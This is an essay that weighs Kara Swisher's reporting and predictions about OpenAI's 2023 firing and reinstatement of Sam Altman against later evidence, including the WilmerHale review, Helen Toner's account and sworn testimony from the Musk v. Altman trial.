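Swisher predicted on CNN that Microsoft would get seats on the board, that the board would grow, and that development would go faster. Microsoft got only a non-voting observer, and gave up that position in July 2024. There was already one public reason to doubt her forecast when she made it, because a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Slashdot said Microsoft had stayed off the board for fear that too much influence would alarm regulators. Swisher came closer when she told Bharara that Microsoft had neither a board seat nor observer status and that she suspected this would change. Gaining an observer was enough to fit that prediction.

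The board did grow, though it started smaller than the one it replaced. Swisher had told Bharara to expect "professional board members" who would give safety more prominence. Taylor and Summers fitted the first part of that description, but it is more doubtful that safety gained prominence. In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI. Leike had led its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved the team and set up a safety and security committee that included Altman. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Disconnect reported.

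His complaint also supports her forecast of faster development but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI was competing with several well-funded companies and might have sped up under the old directors too. Swisher would probably have agreed about the competition. She told Bharara that "AI is not stopping" because there was too much money and power behind it.

### The memoir and the evening with Altman

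Swisher had just finished *Burn Book* when she spoke to Bharara, and it came out on 27 February 2024, so she had little time to reconsider the crisis before publication. The crisis seems to take up only a short passage in the book. Marx's long review for Disconnect discusses the last chapter, which is about AI, but doesn't mention the firing.

In his later article on her coverage, he quotes her as writing that she had "come to know and like" Altman after meeting him in 2005. In his summary of her account, optimists such as Altman faced "doomers" such as Sutskever, who believed that artificial general intelligence was close, that it threatened humanity and that OpenAI was doing too little about it. The doomers took their chance to remove Altman, misjudged their power and lost. He mentions neither effective altruism nor the candour charge in this summary. If his summary is fair, Swisher was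 describing in print a division similar to the one she had called false on CNN.

The passage fits her general view of AI. A blog post by Tony, an academic who recommends the book, quotes her as being "not as afraid of AI" as of the bad people who will use it. Someone with that view would probably have limited patience with directors worried about the technology itself. She did criticize the industry, and the publisher's description on Apple Books lists Altman among the people she "made sweat". But she devoted a chapter to technology figures she admires, including Chesky, who helped Altman during the crisis.

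On 7 March 2024 Altman interviewed Swisher on stage in San Francisco to promote the book. The transcript in City Arts & Lectures' *Kara Swisher in the hot seat!* (2024) shows a friendly evening, with jokes on both sides. Altman wanted to know how she had learned so much about his firing. She would not name her sources but said that "everybody" had talked to her, except Altman himself, who had promised to call back and did so only once the matter was settled. (She had told Bharara that she texted Altman about the firing, and that he answered that he didn't know what to say.)

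Swisher said she started reporting again particularly because people who should have known better were repeating false rumours about Altman's private life. Many of the rumours were anti-gay, and she had checked them and wanted to correct them. This work was useful, but it didn't address whether the board was right.

She also said that she knew "all their personalities", so she could guess what people were up to and then follow it up. This explains her speed, and it probably worked well for executives she had covered for years. Guessing was riskier with the directors. In the Bharara interview she had warned that she would mispronounce Sutskever's name, which does not suggest that she knew him well. A guess about a stranger's motives is also harder to check than a guess about who will resign.

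By now she had a simpler explanation of the crisis. She told Altman it was "just a power struggle" of a kind common at companies that are suddenly very successful. In her view, the board had become too small and unbalanced, and people with a particular point of view had used their power. She accepted that a conflict between "decelerationists" and "accelerationists" lay behind it, calling this "entirely true in terms of point of view". This explanation best reconciles her earlier statements, because people can fight over power while disagreeing about how fast to develop AI. It still leaves out the possibility that the directors acted because they could not believe what Altman told them.

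On City Arts & Lectures, she also expressed irritation with both techno-optimists and people who wanted AI to slow down. She called a techno-optimist manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen "terrible" for dividing the world into friends and enemies of technology, and praised Altman for acknowledging the dangers as well as the benefits. Someone had told her during the crisis that humanity was doomed if she did not help to stop Altman, a warning she compared to the plot of *The Terminator*. She seemed to attribute the remark to a wider group of people who wanted AI to slow down. When Altman asked which board member had said it, she refused to tell him. "You won," she said. "Be generous with your win."

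## How her account compares with the evidence that came out later

When Swisher told Altman in March 2024 that his firing had been "just a power struggle", the directors responsible had explained very little. Three of the four (Sutskever, Toner and McCauley) have since testified under oath, as has Murati, who briefly replaced Altman. All of them accused him of lying to or misleading people. Swisher had reported a version of that complaint on the first night and made light of it.

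### How the explanation for the firing developed

Within hours of becoming interim chief executive, Shear denied that a specific disagreement about safety had caused the firing. This suggested early on that Swisher's account might be incomplete, but it was weak evidence because Shear had taken no part in the decision.

According to Disconnect, the Washington Post reported the day after Altman's return that directors had feared he was trying to remove checks on his power. Its sources described "a pattern of consistent and subtle manipulation". In December, Post reporter Nitasha Tiku added allegations that Altman had been "psychologically abusive" and had pitted employees against each other, conduct that had weighed heavily in the board's decision. Toner was more guarded that month. Fortune (2023) reported that she told the *Wall Street Journal* the goal had been to "strengthen OpenAI and make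 it more able to achieve its mission". Her explanation still fitted Swisher's picture of a nonprofit camp.

On 8 March 2024, the day after Altman and Swisher appeared on stage together, OpenAI published a summary of the investigation into the firing. The law firm WilmerHale had read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. It concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman and that their public statement accurately gave their reasons. It also found that they had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board, which commissioned the review, had an interest in defending Altman's return and reassuring customers about safety. Its admission that the old board's statement was accurate is therefore more persuasive than the findings that served those interests.

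Toner went much further in May 2024, saying that Altman had withheld information for years, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). The directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She said he had an innocuous explanation whenever they raised a concern, until "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

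Two books followed in 2025, Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*. Hagey found some support for Swisher's explanation. In TWiT's podcast *The Optimist's Gambit*, Hagey described "a year-long power struggle about who should be on the board" and specific occasions when the directors felt misled.

The sworn testimony comes from Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of betraying its charitable mission. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so it never decided whether Altman was honest. Altman denied the accusations on the stand, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

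### Profit and safety

OpenAI did have a conflict between its business and its research. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, described it to Nadella and other colleagues in an email on the Sunday morning of the crisis. He wrote that the researchers blamed the division behind products such as ChatGPT for their long waits for GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) published the opening of the email from the court record, and *Why Sam Altman was fired*, an article on an Indian trade site, has the full text.

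This resembles the split Swisher reported, but the researchers in Scott's email wanted the chips to train new models. Since they wanted to build more powerful AI sooner, they were not obviously the cautious side.

Other evidence is closer to Swisher's version. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a September 2022 document in which Murati complained that OpenAI's most cited goal was $100 million in revenue and that Altman did not mind how the company reached it. McCauley testified to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board was really overseeing the business at a time when "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). A summary of a Hagey interview on Audioboom also gives Altman's turn towards making money as the trigger for the conflict.

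WilmerHale's finding and Murati's testimony that her concerns were "completely management related" are evidence against this. But the two sets of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because some of the alleged lies were about safety. In a memo for the independent directors, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether OpenAI's head lawyer thought the GPT-4 Turbo model needed an internal safety review. Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She added that this made it "basically impossible" to know how well they were working, according to Marcus's transcription in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*.

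Swisher reported a real division over how fast to go, but she mistook it for the directors' main complaint. Safety could matter a great deal to them without any dispute over speed, because a director can object to being misled about a safety review without thinking the product is dangerous. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert, made this point at the trial. The lawyers asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said a board could not accept that even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer did not establish that this had happened, and Sutskever admitted that he did not know if the model had gone through the review.

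### Ordinary behaviour for a chief executive

Some of the complaints about Altman sound like ones many startup employees could make about their boss. Murati wrote in 2022 that he caused "constant panic" about projects and people, kept changing priorities and wanted everything done fast. If the directors had nothing else, Swisher's joke about a typical Silicon Valley chief executive would have been a fair answer.

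Sutskever, one of the four people who fired Altman, had also agreed with Swisher that a director who criticised the company in print should perhaps go. In his October 2025 deposition, he called it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish an article like Toner's, and said he had at one point supported asking Toner to leave (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

Toner said Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board while they were already discussing whether to fire him. McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" caused by his behaviour, and of "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But Seetharaman quotes Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official,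 who testified that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings.

Chief executives often manage their boards, and WilmerHale did not think Altman's conduct required his removal. But McCauley testified, according to The Mendocino Voice, that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. Directors who could not rely on Altman's word could hardly supervise him. The later evidence undercuts this claim of Swisher's more than the other three.

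### How far to trust Sutskever and Murati

Much of the case against Altman came from Sutskever and Murati, who both worked under him. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, probably at D'Angelo's request. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. Sutskever testified that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

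The memo had serious weaknesses. It claimed that the startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He did not speak to other people named in the memo either, explaining that "it didn't occur to me". He said he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge.

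Sutskever may also have had a grievance. Scott wrote that Altman had promoted Jakub Pachocki, who used to work for Sutskever, to lead major research, and that Sutskever took it very hard. This supports Swisher's first-night report of tension over "role and influence", and her later remark that OpenAI had demoted Sutskever a little. But Scott worked for a company that wanted Altman back, and he was guessing at Sutskever's feelings.

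There are still reasons to take the accusations seriously. Murati, who dealt with Altman constantly, repeated the central one under oath, giving firsthand evidence for it. Sutskever had little to gain by exaggerating, because he still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Toner and McCauley also had their own experiences to draw on. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026) reports that Toner named Sutskever's approach as the starting point for the firing, but she also testified that she was already used to the board knowing little.

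Sutskever and Murati both signed the employee letter, and Murati was the first to sign. In November 2023 their signatures seemed to show that the board had no case. Sutskever has since testified that he signed to try to save the company from destruction, which doesn't mean he had decided he was wrong about Altman. Murati exchanged 78 texts with Altman on the Sunday night and Monday morning about his possible return. Toner complained that Murati showed no interest in telling her staff how much she had influenced the directors in her conversations with them. Swisher's scoop about the letter was accurate, but neither she nor her readers could see that two of its signatories had supplied much of the evidence for the firing.

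### An inexperienced board

This judgment has held up best. Sutskever said the process was rushed "because the board was inexperienced" in board matters. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry, without notice to key stakeholders and without letting Altman respond. The directors did not expect to destabilise the company. Sutskever also misjudged the employees he had worked with for years, saying he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way".

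Swisher was also right that Microsoft got little notice. Scott wrote that Murati called him and Nadella 10 to 15 minutes before the directors spoke to Altman, whereas Fortune had reported one minute's warning.

The directors had a reason for secrecy. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Toner later said that Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the board if he had known. Altman's return within five days makes those fears look reasonable, and Swisher gave them too little weight when she criticised the board for surprising everyone.

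But secrecy doesn't excuse what the directors did next. They told Murati of their decision late on Thursday, made her interim chief executive the next day, and then needed her to vouch for the decision. According to Toner, Murati didn't want the job unless the board could "legitimize" the firing, and was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" without realising "that she was the wind". Toner is criticising Murati here, but the directors had made the company's future depend on her support before they knew they had it.

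### Effective altruism and fear of AI

Scott partly blamed effective altruism. He wrote that two directors were "effective altruism folks" who would like endless money to build advanced AI "just to study and ponder", and that this made them receptive to Sutskever. He gave no evidence that they wanted this, and it seems inconsistent with the fear of AI that Swisher attributed to the "P(doom) people".

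Some later testimony suggests that the directors' beliefs about AI mattered. Murati texted Altman during the crisis that the directors did not care if everyone quit and did not want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence). Sutskever confirmed that Toner told executives, in effect, that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. He also testified about a proposal that weekend for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which company had approached the other, but he remembered Toner as the director most supportive of the idea. His testimony gives slightly more support to Swisher's garbled remark connecting Toner with Anthropic.

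But the merger talks began after the firing, and Sutskever said they were extremely brief. A board that had just lost its chief executive and was losing its staff could have wanted new leaders for practical reasons. Not wanting Altman to control AGI reflects a fear about Altman at least as much as about the technology. Toner denied that a technical advance had frightened the board, and neither Sutskever's memo nor Murati's complaints depended on effective altruism.

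Swisher was closer to the later evidence when she said that the departures of other directors in 2023 had upset the balance of the board. Sutskever testified that he had been waiting for a time when most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", and that a run of departures had brought this about. So the change in membership made the firing possible. Swisher had called the group that gained control the "P(doom) people", but Sutskever needed only a majority willing to hear a case against Altman.

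### Whether she carried Altman's version

Paris Marx charges in Disconnect that Swisher was a "central conduit" for Altman's campaign to return. He says she used the vague phrase about candour to suggest that the board had no real reason for firing Altman and was settling a factional dispute, making him the victim. Marx thinks she neglected Altman's treatment of employees because she wanted to stay close to him. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of Altman, made a similar complaint after Toner's interview. He quotes a post in which Swisher wrote, "A clod of a board stays consistent to its cloddery", and says she blocked him on X for defending the directors.

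Parts of her coverage did match what Altman's side was saying. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". One of Swisher's sources on Altman's side used the word "coup" that Friday. Her later account of a demoted Sutskever and an inexperienced board influenced by effective altruists also resembles Scott's email. This doesn't prove that she got her account from Microsoft or Altman, but several people with an interest in his return were telling much the same story, and a reporter who heard it from each of them could easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

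Swisher said Altman did not call her during the crisis, so Marx's charge holds only if it also covers Altman's allies. People who call a reporter during a dispute usually want something, and Altman's supporters were numerous and eager to talk. The directors had legal reasons to be careful, and Murati was not telling even her own staff what she had told the directors. Swisher seemed aware that her sources were selected in this way. When Altman remarked that some people honour confidentiality obligations and some do not, she replied that most don't, "which is good for me".

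There is a good defence of her work during the five days. She quoted a source who approved of the firing and reported that the directors found Altman manipulative. She also disclosed that she liked him, which Marcus overlooks when he complains that she should have disclosed the friendship. The board gave reporters one sentence and then a memo with no examples, and its most important witnesses had changed sides. Even a more sceptical reporter might not have found that week the memo or the screenshots that came out later.

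Swisher did not know the directors' reasons, which was grounds for withholding judgment on whether they had any, but she said on CNN that they should resign. She told Altman in March 2024 that journalists should not hide their point of view, and that she had learned from Mossberg, who would "do all the reporting" before deciding what he thought. She was open about her own view, but by Mossberg's standard she reached it too early.

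The defence is also weaker for her later statements. By the time she spoke to Preet Bharara, the Post had already reported the fears about manipulation and unchecked power. Tiku's article came out more than two months before *Burn Book*, perhaps too late to change the printed text but not too late to affect what she said on stage in San Francisco. There Swisher kept to her account of the firing and told Altman that she hoped OpenAI would be "the Google of this century and not the Netscape". They had first met at Loopt, his location-sharing startup. According to Toner, Loopt's managers twice asked its board to remove him for "deceptive and chaotic behavior".

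### Altman and the firing since mid-2024

Marcus wrote after Toner's interview that, to his knowledge, Swisher had not responded to it in public. A year later, she interviewed Hagey and Hao about their books in *Sam Altman, OpenAI and the Future of Artificial (General) Intelligence*, an episode of On with Kara Swisher released on 22 May 2025. According to its description, the episode covers Altman's background, the firing (by then nicknamed "the Blip") and how he used OpenAI's nonprofit status to recruit researchers and win over Musk.

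Swisher gave 52 minutes to two reporters who had documented the distrust she had passed over. The question in the description, "But who is Sam Altman?", is also more open than her remarks in 2023, when she thought she knew the answer. This is not evidence that she had changed her mind about the directors, and there has been no widely reported retraction of what she said about them.
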